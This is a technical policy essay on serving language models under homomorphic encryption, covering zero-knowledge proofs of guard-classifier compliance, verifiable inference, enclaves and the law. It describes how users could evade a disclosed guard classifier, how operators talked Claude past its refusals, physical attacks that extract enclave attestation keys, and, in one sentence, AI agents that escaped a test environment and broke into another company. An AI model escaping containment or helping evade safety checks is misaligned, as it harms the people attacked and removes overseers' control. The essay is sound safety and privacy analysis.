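The user's proof guards against forbidden prompts. The provider's proof guards the user against a cheaper model or a doctored classifier.

The user's zero-knowledge proof has three properties. Completeness means that a user whose prompt the classifier accepts can always produce a valid proof. Soundness means that a user whose prompt the classifier rejects has only a negligible chance of producing one. Zero knowledge means that the provider learns nothing about the prompt except that the classifier accepts it. Formally, a simulator given only $c$ and $C$ could produce a proof that looks the same.

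If the classifier rejects a prompt, the device can't make a proof and has no reason to send anything. The provider therefore isn't alerted to the rejection, as it would be with a revealed verdict bit, and can't count a user's failed attempts.

### From a neural network to a provable circuit

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, so designers first convert the classifier's weights and intermediate values to scaled integers. Proving floating-point arithmetic is possible but very slow. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimated that proving the weight multiplications for one token in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B would take 34 hours with floating-point numbers, and measured 95 seconds with integers.

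Because the arithmetic is done modulo $p$, a dishonest prover could pass off a wrong sum as correct. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 60 equals 19, so a prover could claim that the sum is 19 unless the proof also shows that the true total is below 101. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), $p$ is about two billion, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach a quarter of $p$. Solberg therefore attaches bounds to every step.

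**Matrix products.** The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a long sum of products without recomputing it. Suppose a prover claims that the dot product of the weights (2, 1, −1, 3) and the input (1, 2, 3, 4) is 13. The prover and verifier label the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. They then extend the weights to a function $w(x,y)$ and the input to a function $v(x,y)$, each of which is linear in each variable and matches its list at those positions.

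1. The prover adds up the products over $y$, leaves $x$ open and sends $g(x) = 4 + 7x - 2x^2$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 9 = 13$.
2. The verifier picks a random $x$, say 5, and computes $g(5) = -11$. The prover sends the products at $x = 5$ as a polynomial in $y$, $h(y) = -143 + 251y + 24y^2$. The verifier checks that $h(0) + h(1) = -143 + 132 = -11$.
3. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 2, and computes $h(2) = 455$. It then checks that $w(5,2) \times v(5,2) = 35 \times 13 = 455$.

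The verifier has used only one value of each function. If the prover had claimed 14, it would have had to send a false $g$. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so an $x$ chosen at random from billions of values would almost certainly expose the difference in a later step. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. A matrix product reduces to one such sum, at a random row and column of the extended matrices. In practice, the prover derives the random values from a hash of its own messages, so it can write the proof without waiting for the verifier.

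**Nonlinear functions.** For GELU or the exponential in softmax, the designers publish a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. In the LogUp method, each use of an entry $t$ adds $1/(X - t)$ to a total, where $X$ is random. If the prover looked up 3, 3 and 5, the total is $2/(X-3) + 1/(X-5)$. The prover also states how often it used each table entry, and the verifier checks that these counts give the same total. If the prover looked up 4 and 4 is not in the table, the lookup would add a term with no counterpart. But the totals are computed modulo $p$, so $p$ copies of that term would add up to zero and go undetected. This could happen in Sable, which has about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, so Solberg splits them into groups smaller than $p$.

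The table entries also have to be spaced closely enough. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yoon and colleagues found inputs to the normalisation step ranging from 0 to 65,461. A table with 65,536 entries had a spacing of about one, so 66 per cent of the inputs were mapped to the entry for zero, and perplexity rose by a factor of about 1,500. A table with 16.8 million entries fixed the problem, but tables of that size slow down proving. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged two other tables to this size in GPT-2 Small, proving time rose from 103 to 266 seconds.

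**Weights.** The last step of a sum-check requires a value of $w$, which the prover must take from the agreed weights. The prover commits to these weights beforehand, for example with a Merkle tree, which hashes the data in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. The prover then shows that each value it uses is consistent with that root. If the model is openly released, anyone can recompute the root from its weights.

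### Proving times

zkLLM, from 2024, was one of the first systems to prove models with billions of parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, and *DiFR* (2025) gives 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter version, plus 986 seconds for commitments. A year later, Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, concentrated on much smaller models.

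Some newer systems prove only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) commit to the values at the boundaries between parts of the model, then prove the first part, the last part and a few others chosen at random. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) also proves random samples, but takes them from the ordinary floating-point run. The table's figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, come from Solberg's description.

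| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One inference | About 22 s on a CPU | — | Yes |
| Lim and Yong (2026) | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 s | 4.6 MB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
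| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3-0.6B | Samples from one response | 450 s | 8.4 MB | Not yet fully proved |

According to Solberg, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, though a newer GPU may account for some of the difference. Proving with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. FlashProve is the fastest of these systems relative to model size, partly because Maverick uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, FlashProve's proof covers only the choice of one token after the 1,024 tokens.

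Sable is fast but unsuitable for the user's proof because it reveals some of the model's intermediate values, which depend on the prompt. Those values also depend on the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model.

Converting a model to integers also changes its behaviour. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely next token as the ordinary model at 86.3 per cent of positions. A guard's yes-or-no result should change less often, but the policy would still have to name the integer version as official, because a prompt near the threshold could pass one version and fail the other.

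### Tying the proof to the ciphertext

A proof that the guard accepted some prompt is useless if the device can encrypt a different one. The user's proof must therefore also show that the ciphertext encrypts the accepted prompt under the same key that was used to make the server's evaluation keys. For example, the toy ciphertext (8, 2) modulo 101 decrypts to 8 × 5 + 2 = 42 with the key 5, but to 8 × 10 + 2 = 82 with the key 10. Suppose 42 stands for a harmless prompt and 82 for a harmful one. A dishonest user could prove compliance with the key 5 but give the server evaluation keys made from the key 10. The server would then answer the harmful prompt. In real CKKS, a properly random $a$ leaves only one plausible key for each ciphertext, but a dishonest user could choose an $a$ that leaves more than one.

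To prevent this, the device can register a commitment to its secret key, and every later proof can refer to that commitment. The device would also have to prove once that its evaluation keys come from the same secret key. For Bel-0, that proof would cover 45 gigabytes of data.

By a rough count, binding each prompt might take about as long as proving a guard classifier the size of BERT-base. With Llama-3-8B and Cachemir's parameters, 128 tokens fill 16 ciphertexts with 65,536 coefficients each. The proof has to show that the error in each coefficient is small, which takes about a million range checks. The classifier needs 4.7 million lookups for GELU alone on the same prompt. However, the coefficients have hundreds of bits and don't fit into the small numbers that fast proof systems use, which could multiply the work of binding several times. A system with a more compact upload, such as Bel-0,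 might need less.

A proof that covers the encryption also closes two gaps in the encrypted checks. First, a lookup in the model's vocabulary table shows that every encrypted vector matches a real token. Second, a guard such as BERT can use a different vocabulary from the model if the proof shows that both lists of tokens spell the same text.

Under multiparty computation, the device can commit to each server's share of the prompt. Each server checks its own share against the commitment, and the proof shows that the committed shares add up to a prompt the guard accepts.

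### Zero-knowledge middleboxes

The closest working precedent comes from network filtering. Schools in the United States have to block adult websites, and their networks usually do this by reading DNS queries, which browsers send to look up a site's address. Browsers increasingly encrypt these queries. In *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, Grubbs, Arun and colleagues (2022) proposed that the browser send a proof of compliance with each encrypted query to the middlebox, the machine on the local network that enforces the policy. The website and the DNS server need no changes.

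The proof decrypts the query inside the circuit, extracts the domain name, and shows that the name isn't on the blocklist. For the last step, the network sorts its blocklist of two million domains and puts it in a Merkle tree. The browser proves that two neighbouring entries fall on either side of the requested name, so the name can't be on the list.

Grubbs and colleagues faced the same problem of two keys, because a dishonest client can construct a TLS message that decrypts to a different text under each key. Their first solution repeated the whole key exchange inside the proof and took 94 seconds. A shortcut that uses a check value from the server reduced this to 16.5 seconds, and the browser has to complete this step only once per connection. After that, each DNS query took 3.1 seconds to prove, and decryption made up nearly half of the circuit. In a simpler test that checked only whether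 a connection carried web traffic, establishing the key and decrypting made up 99 per cent of the circuit. The proofs were 128 bytes long, and the middlebox could check each one in less than 5 milliseconds.

Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues cut the added delay to less than 300 milliseconds in *Zombie*. TLS can encrypt a message by combining it with a random-looking pad that doesn't depend on the message, so the browser can prove the pad correct while the user is idle. The same approach should work for CKKS, because the $-a \cdot s + e$ part of a ciphertext doesn't depend on the prompt. A device could prepare that part and prove it correct before the user types anything.

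These systems enforce policies with exact definitions, such as a list of domains or a pattern of characters. Even checking for a pattern takes 1 to 2 milliseconds per byte in Zombie. Neither system is designed to stop a determined user. Grubbs and colleagues deliberately allow VPNs and messages encrypted a second time, because they consider blocking all evasion censorship. A school filter is still useful despite these gaps, but a provider trying to stop someone from designing a virus can't accept them as easily.

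### A guard on the user's laptop

A BERT-size guard has about as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, so the proving times for GPT-2 give a rough idea of how long a proof for the guard would take. zkGPT takes about 22 seconds on a CPU. The system that Yoon and colleagues tested takes 103 seconds, and *NanoZK* (2026) projects about 14 minutes. On a laptop a third as fast as the test machines, the first two would take about one minute and five minutes.

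Longer prompts would add to this. Yoon and colleagues count 823,000 lookups for GELU and softmax. GELU alone takes 36,864 lookups per token in GPT-2 Small, so their test text had at most 22 tokens. Extra tokens may add little proving time at first. When Lim and Yong doubled a text from 8 to 16 tokens on the larger TinyLlama, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of the work depends on the weights. At greater lengths, attention accounts for most of the proving time. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time at 512 tokens.

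Memory could be a bigger obstacle than time. In NanoZK's tests, an older system called EZKL handled vectors of 512 numbers but ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when preparing a larger circuit. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 numbers, and many laptops have only 16 gigabytes of memory.

If the guard and the binding take one minute each, a user would wait about two minutes for the provider to have a valid proof. The server could start the encrypted inference immediately and withhold the answer until the proof arrived. Bel-0 takes about a minute to write 100 tokens, so the proof would add roughly one minute to an answer of that length and nothing to a long one. Running the guard under encryption delays the first token by only a few seconds but uses the provider's GPUs, whereas with a proof the user's laptop does nearly all the computation.

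This arrangement makes sense only if the guard is much smaller than the model. Llama Guard is as large as Bel-0's model, Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone whose computer could generate a zero-knowledge proof that Llama Guard ran correctly could also run Llama 3.1 8B locally and would not need the provider.

### Proving that the server did its part

The systems in the table prove computations on plaintext. To prove that it ran the agreed computation on a ciphertext, a provider would need verifiable homomorphic encryption, in which the proof covers every rotation, key switch and bootstrapping. CKKS already uses exact integer arithmetic, so the provider wouldn't have to quantise anything further, but it would have to prove many more operations than for the plaintext model. If the proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the encrypted inference, the same factor as for Sable, a 500-token answer from Bel-0 would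 need about 30 GPU-hours of proving. At $1.73 per GPU-hour, this would raise the answer's price from $1.13 to more than $50. The factor could be very different for CKKS, so this is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

Such a proof would be valuable because many attacks on encrypted checks depend on the server secretly running a different computation. It would expose a classifier that searches for a journalist's name, or a server that sends specially prepared ciphertexts to extract the user's key.

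Sampling reduces the work of proving, but it detects some kinds of cheating better than others. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model gets almost every part of the computation wrong, so a few samples will catch it. Altering only one part is much harder to detect. In Lim and Yong's run with Llama-2-70B, the verifier would have caught a single false part with a probability of 3 in 161, or 1.9 per cent. FlashProve-Next by default tolerates errors in up to almost half of the computation, and it does not cover external classifiers, which need a separate commitment. To reassure users about surveillance, a provider would have to prove the whole classifier every time and could sample the rest.

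Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, verify inference with hidden test tokens instead of proofs. The user's device places three test tokens at random positions in the encrypted prompt and blocks attention between them and the real text. It then compares the model's output scores for the test tokens with scores that a trusted party computed in advance. The server can't tell which tokens are tests, so it has to run the right model on every token. The differences summed to at most 10.9 for an honest server and at least 471 for every altered model tested, including one with a single extra training step.

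The gap would be narrower under CKKS, whose results are approximate. Three positions have about 384,000 scores with Llama's vocabulary, so an average error of 0.001 per score would add up to 384. The server could also skip one token of a 100-token prompt and still pass 97 per cent of the time. The method tests the language model, but to test a guard in the same way, the user would need inputs whose correct verdicts the server couldn't guess. That is difficult because a verdict is a single bit, which is easy to guess.

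**Checking a secret list.** A proof about committed weights shows only that the provider used those weights, so users also need evidence about what the provider committed to. Scheffler and Mayer consider such transparency a particularly promising research subject. For a list of image fingerprints, the provider could publish the root of a Merkle tree, which users could compare to confirm that everyone faced the same list. Several independent child-protection organisations could inspect the entries and sign the root. The provider could also prove that a particular image is not on the list by using neighbouring entries, as in the DNS filter.

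Classifiers are harder to check because they have no entries to inspect. A provider could commit to a secret classifier and prove how it scores a public set of test prompts. This would show that the classifier is about as accurate as announced, but it would not reveal a hidden response to one journalist's name unless the test prompts included that name. An outside auditor with access to the weights could look further but might still miss it.

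### Limits of an accepted proof

The user's proof shows only that $C$ accepted the prompt, not that the prompt is harmless. If the guard misses an attack, the attacker gets a valid proof for it. Separate proofs for each prompt would be especially weak against attacks spread over several turns, so the device would have to prove that $C$ accepted the whole conversation each time. Even then, a new account would start with no conversation history.

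Disclosing the classifier makes it easier to evade. The device needs the weights of $C$ to run it, and a user who has them can search for wordings that $C$ accepts. A laptop can probably test thousands of variants a minute on a BERT-size classifier, and it can use the classifier's gradients to find which words to change. The provider sees none of these attempts. Scheffler and Mayer give a fragile classifier as an example of something a service might need to keep secret for this reason.

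Grubbs and colleagues describe a way to hide a blocklist from the people it applies to. The network operator transforms every blocked domain with a secret key and shares only the results. The browser gets the domain it wants to visit transformed with the same key, without revealing the domain, then proves that the result isn't on the transformed list. This works because the policy only has to compare names. If the policy used a neural network, the two sides would have to compute the score jointly under encryption, which would mean using the encrypted guard again, with its overhead.

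Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with much less computing power than the model can block every harmful prompt. An attacker can disguise a harmful prompt so that the model can decode it but the filter can't. This limit applies to a guard small enough to run on a laptop.

When the device proves that the guard accepts the prompt, the answer doesn't exist yet. The device could later prove that the guard accepts the answer, but by then the user has decrypted it. The provider could refuse the next request until it receives that proof. This would stop the user from building on a forbidden answer in the same account, but not from keeping it. To withhold a forbidden answer, the server has to check it inside the encrypted computation, before the user can decrypt it.

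## Whether to serve a model without inspection, and to whom

No known check fully replaces a provider's ability to read prompts. Providers therefore have to decide whether to offer encrypted inference and, if so, for which models and to which customers. The decision depends largely on how much harm inspection prevents and on what someone intent on misuse could do without the provider.

### Watching users or watching models

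Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of Signal, argued against monitoring users in *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that Conversations with Tyler published on 25 November 2026. Constantin reports that he said AI companies are building "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it. He said people confess things to chatbots because the conversation feels private, when it is really "a huge group chat". He thinks law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect. His reason, given in a 2013 essay, is that people had to be able to break the laws against marijuana and same-sex relationships before the public could see that those laws were wrong.

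Marlinspike would instead have the laboratories monitor their general models with narrow ones, each trained to recognise one kind of bad behaviour. Cowen mentioned the breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts. Marlinspike said it does.

His proposal is well suited to models that misbehave on their own, and a developer can do much of this checking in tests that don't use customers' conversations. It is less useful against people who deceive a well-behaved model. The operators in the 2025 espionage case told Claude that they worked for security firms, and no examination of Claude's tendencies would have exposed that lie. Tests could have measured how easily such stories overcome the model's refusals, but the operators could still have tried new ones.

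The laboratories' case for monitoring rests largely on misuse of this kind. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs served to catch it, and the companies' threat reports contain real cases that they could not have found otherwise. The companies can also reply to Marlinspike that software does most of the reading and that staff see only a small, suspicious fraction of chats. But his objection doesn't depend on how many people read the chats, because once software scores everyone's chats, a new owner or government only has to change what the software looks for.

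Monitoring also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, recall that OpenAI controversially did not alert the police in the case of the February 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, although it had referred other cases to police. The victims' side is now suing the company over what it knew or should have known.

### Messages to people and prompts to a machine

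Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues ask in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) whether an AI feature can process such messages without breaking that guarantee. Under the guarantee, nobody else may learn anything computed from the text, even its first letter or whether it contains a given word.

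Homomorphic encryption would meet the confidentiality standard set by Knodel and colleagues, according to *AI Assistants*, an NYU DeTaIL Lab blog post by some of the same researchers. A guard classifier's verdict depends on the text, so a provider that learns even that one bit breaks the confidentiality guarantee. A blind gate hides the verdict from the provider, but it may fail another of the researchers' conditions, that the service use a person's messages only to fulfil that person's requests, because few users request a safety check on themselves. Knodel and colleagues also recommend processing messages on the user's own device where possible and leaving AI features off until users turn them on.

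The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, takes a similar position. It wants AI features kept out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, and it opposes any feature that lowers the existing level of security. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026), EFF's Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone than about AI on a company's server, even inside an enclave. Consent is also difficult in group chats, because if one member asks an assistant for a summary, the assistant receives messages from people who never agreed to this.

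It is less clear that the same standard should apply to chatbot prompts. Christakis and Swire set out both sides. A messaging company only carries what two people write to each other, whereas a chatbot's provider runs one end of the conversation and produces text that it can't inspect. But the decision looks much the same, because in both cases a company makes content unreadable to itself and a government has to judge whether police access justifies the loss of privacy for everyone else.

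Answering a question seems importantly different from carrying it, because a company whose model answers a question about nerve agents contributes something, while a company that only carries the question adds nothing. This is a reason to check answers, though not necessarily to have staff read them. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* points out that users often treat an assistant as a personal tool, although it belongs to a company that controls access to the data.

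Swire has argued for years that the police exaggerate how much encryption hides from them, given that they can now get location records, device metadata, cloud backups and much else. This argument is good when the police already have a suspect, but weaker when the chat is the only sign of a plan, as with the chikungunya grant application.

Chats that the provider can't read can also hurt the user. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, noted that if a private chatbot gives harmful medical or legal advice and keeps no log, nobody can investigate afterwards (Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption*, 2026). An encrypted service could still allow an investigation if the user's device stored a copy of the conversation, signed by the server to show that it is genuine.

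### Could misusers run the model themselves?

One argument for encrypted inference is that it gives people who would misuse a model nothing they don't already have. Anyone can run a model with public weights on their own computer, where no provider can read the prompts. By this argument, losing inspection matters only to the extent that the hosted model is better than the models people can download.

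For Bel-0, the argument is almost impossible to rebut. At four bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop, where it runs much faster and costs nothing per answer.

Large open models are harder to run. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of eight B200 GPUs, so a comfortable setup would need about sixteen. Few individuals own such hardware, but at $4 per GPU-hour anyone can rent it for $64 an hour, and companies that rent out GPUs don't normally read what their customers compute. Encrypted inference on a model of this size would be far more expensive. The earlier estimate for one question with a long context was about 3,200 GPU-hours, or more than eight days on the sixteen rented GPUs. As long as encryption costs this much, a misuser with money would do much better to rent GPUs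 and run an open model unencrypted.

A cheap encrypted service would weaken the argument, because it would also reach people who can't set up a server or don't want to. Convenience evidently matters. The people in Anthropic's threat reports could have used free, open models without being monitored, yet they chose Claude, and some worked hard to evade its safeguards. They presumably thought Claude was better, easier to use or both. But some had alternatives, such as the local model that ran the Malian surveillance system.

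The argument also fails for closed models that are ahead of open ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old and describe general ability, so the gap could be larger for a specific dangerous skill.

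A provider could account for this lag by waiting some months after a closed model's release before offering encryption for it. If it waits eight months and open models catch up in a dangerous skill after four, encryption gives misusers nothing they couldn't already download, but if open models take fourteen months, the encrypted service gives misusers a six-month head start. Testing open models for that skill would be safer than relying on an average lag, especially since developers can stop releasing their weights at any time.

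### Restricting customers, models and knowledge

**Vetted organisations.** A provider could offer encryption only to organisations it has checked, such as hospitals, law firms and banks. These organisations have good reasons for secrecy and a lot to lose if caught misusing a model. They can also take over the inspection. If a hospital holds the secret key, it can run an ordinary guard classifier on its employees' prompts before encrypting them. The provider can also require the hospital by contract to keep records for an outside auditor to open after an incident. The provider then has to trust the hospital, but not every person who works there.

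However, customers can pass their access on to others, as the platform behind the chikungunya request did. With encrypted inference, Anthropic could have noticed the amount of traffic, but not who was sending the requests or what they were about.

Vetting also excludes many of the people who most need privacy, such as dissidents and journalists who work alone. Knodel and colleagues point out that encryption protects people better when nearly everybody uses it. If one political group makes up most of an app's users, having the app reveals something about a person's politics, however good the encryption is. An encrypted chatbot limited to a short list of approved customers would have too few users to offer that protection.

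A provider could instead set a capability threshold, offering encryption to everyone but only for models too weak to help much with weapons or serious cyberattacks. Users would lose little today, because fully encrypted inference works only on small models. The threshold would also fit current practice, since Anthropic's classifiers already block less on its weaker models.

Developers test a model before release to determine whether it is below the threshold, but users sometimes find prompts or tools afterwards that improve its performance. A provider that can read prompts may notice this and tighten its safeguards, but one that can't needs a larger safety margin from the start. A threshold also doesn't prevent misuse that requires little ability, such as writing fake dating profiles.

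Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, these models did much worse on questions about such weapons and about as well on other subjects. They still did worse on the weapons questions after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material.

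Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is attractive for encrypted inference because it works without access to the prompt. Users of a hosted model can't retrain it, so the provider might also get by with cheaper methods that suppress knowledge after training, even though retraining easily undoes them. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Someone with the right scientific papers could paste them in, and under encryption nobody would notice. Bel-0's limit of 128 tokens makes this impractical for now.

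Filtering is also much harder in subjects where the same skill can be used for both harm and useful work. For example, a model that can't find security flaws in a program is worse at fixing them.

### Automated checks inside an enclave

An enclave avoids many of these compromises. A full-size guard model inside it can read the whole conversation, including each answer before the user gets it. It runs at almost normal speed, while an encrypted guard would need minutes.

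Marlinspike's own chatbot, Confer, uses an enclave. The user's device generates and keeps the key, and people with enough technical knowledge can check which code the server is running (Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*). Confer stores conversations only in encrypted form, and according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted, it can't link users to their email or network addresses. Confer gives Marlinspike a commercial interest in his argument, though he told Cowen that the big laboratories could build such a service themselves.

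Meta did so on a much larger scale. Incognito Chat, which it announced on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app, runs the Muse Spark model in an enclave built on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. Each request first passes through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which knows the user's network address but can't read the request. Meta's servers receive the encrypted request without the address, and an anonymous credential shows only that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp account. Meta thus gives up account information that a provider of homomorphic encryption would normally still have. Web searches are a partial exception to the secrecy, because the queries leave the enclave for outside search companies, though without the user's identity. Tech Times reports a limit of five queries per prompt and 100 characters per query.

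Christakis and Swire describe moderation "inside the bubble", where the model or separate safety classifiers in the enclave can refuse a request without Meta learning the prompt, the verdict or the refusal. They name Llama Guard 2 among the classifiers, but cite a general Meta post about Llama 3, so the current set may be different. They also write that Meta temporarily blocks users who repeatedly try to get round the safeguards, and that this can work entirely inside the enclave. But if the enclave erases its data after each request and every session starts afresh, a block can't last long, because a persistent attacker could open a new chat.

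An enclave could retain more information about past requests. Its code could count refusals per account, release monthly totals, or disclose a conversation to a reviewer after a set number of alarms. The attestation would let users confirm which rule was in force before they sent anything, if the code was public and someone had examined it. This is an advantage over an encrypted guard, though publishing the classifier would again make it easier to evade.

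Users still have to trust the software. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's pre-launch audit, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One could have let a malicious hypervisor read protected memory by supplying a false description of the machine's hardware. Meta fixed the serious problems before launch. A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing WhatsApp's message summaries, which use the same system, and confirmed that the service keeps no data. It also warned that Meta and the relay company could identify users if they worked together.

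Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed a probe between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption in these chips is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat therefore knows that a value has repeated, and the pattern can reveal a secret number $k$ that the chip uses when it signs an attestation. The rest is simple arithmetic. If the signature is $(r, s)$ and $h$ is the hash of the signed message, the signing key is

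$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \pmod n$$

where $n$ is a public modulus. With $n = 101$, $k = 5$, $h = 3$ and the signature (7, 55), $sk - h$ is 272, or 70 modulo 101. The inverse of 7 is 29, because 7 × 29 = 203, which is 1 modulo 101. The key is therefore 29 × 70 = 2,030, or 10 modulo 101.

Anyone with a server's attestation key can sign attestations for an enclave that doesn't exist, and a user's device would then send its prompts to an ordinary server. Chuang and colleagues got keys from current Intel and AMD machines and showed they could also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Another attack from the same month, Battering RAM, uses a $50 device that secretly redirects memory addresses on servers with older memory. Intel and AMD say they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks.

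A data centre's operator can probe the hardware more easily than an outside hacker because the operator already has physical access. For this reason, dkg argues in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that the promises of confidential computing are especially weak against a company as powerful as Meta, and recommends running the model on one's own hardware. Revoking trust in chips with a published flaw can also be slow. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, some vulnerable machines in 2022 still passed attestation months after disclosure.

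Homomorphic encryption doesn't have this weakness, because the operator has no key to extract. Its security depends on mathematics instead, and it isn't certain to last. When Cowen asked whether AI's recent mathematical results might break cryptography, Marlinspike answered, "I don't know." If someone did break the encryption, any provider that had stored old ciphertexts could read them.

For most users, the enclave is the more practical choice today. It runs strong models with long contexts, keeps the prompt from staff and advertisers, and can enforce at least part of a usage policy. People who need protection from the operator itself still have a reason to wait for something better.

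### What the law requires

The main duties to report apply to what a provider knows.

| | Reporting what the provider knows | Searching for it | Reporting AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Apparent child sexual abuse material | No federal duty | State laws, such as California's |
| European Union | Suspected crimes that threaten life, for hosting services | No general duty for intermediaries | Serious incidents with the most capable models |
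| United Kingdom | Detected child abuse content, for services under the Online Safety Act; information that could prevent terrorism | The regulator can require scanning on those services | No general AI-specific duty |

**United States.** Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, online providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they have actual knowledge of it. The section doesn't require them to monitor users or search for such material. Federal law lets providers disclose messages in an emergency, but doesn't generally require them to report a user who seems to be planning violence.

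California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Encryption may prevent developers from discovering these incidents. From July 2027, another California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they have referred users to crisis services. An enclave could release that number without revealing any conversation text, but a provider using homomorphic encryption would need an extra protocol to count the referrals because it can't detect them itself.

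**European Union.** The Digital Services Act rules out any general duty for online intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store. Lawyers disagree about when a chatbot counts as an intermediary, since it produces the text itself. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must "keep track of" serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines that run from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The shortest is two days, for disruption of critical infrastructure.

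A provider of encrypted inference could learn of such incidents from the police, the press or its customers. It is unsettled whether that would be enough to "keep track of" them. The EU's data protection law, however, gives providers a reason to encrypt, because it requires companies to protect personal data by appropriate means and lists encryption as one of them.

The UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. The government said in 2023 that Ofcom would do so only once this was technically feasible. The Act was written for services on which users share content or search several websites, so it left out some one-to-one chatbots. Ministers announced in February 2026 that they would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. It is still unclear how a service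 that can't read its chats would comply.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act goes further by letting the government secretly order a telecommunications operator to keep the ability to remove encryption that the operator, or someone acting for it, has applied. Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users in February 2025 after reports of such an order. With homomorphic encryption, the user's device encrypts the prompt, but usually with the provider's software. No court has decided whether the provider could be forced to change that software.

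In practice, being unable to read the text is a defence against a duty to report what the provider knows, because a provider that never learns of a crime has nothing to report. Christakis and Swire summarise this as "no knowledge, no liability". They add that monitoring can count against a company, since every alarm it records is evidence that it knew.

Legal risk affects the choice between encrypted checks. A provider that receives verdict bits accumulates a record of alarms that it cannot investigate, most of them probably false. After a disaster, a plaintiff could point to the alarm that was real. A blind gate creates no such record because the provider never sees the verdicts. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer the design that reveals least to the provider, even if verdicts would help identify repeat offenders.

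The defence is much weaker against claims that the provider should have known, or that it designed the product badly. Plaintiffs can argue that the company knew some users would misuse its chatbot and chose a design that prevented it from detecting the misuse. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a defendant believed something was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. General awareness that some customers are criminals is probably not enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew the group behind it used their services. A provider can also show that it encrypts prompts to protect its customers, not to avoid learning about crimes.

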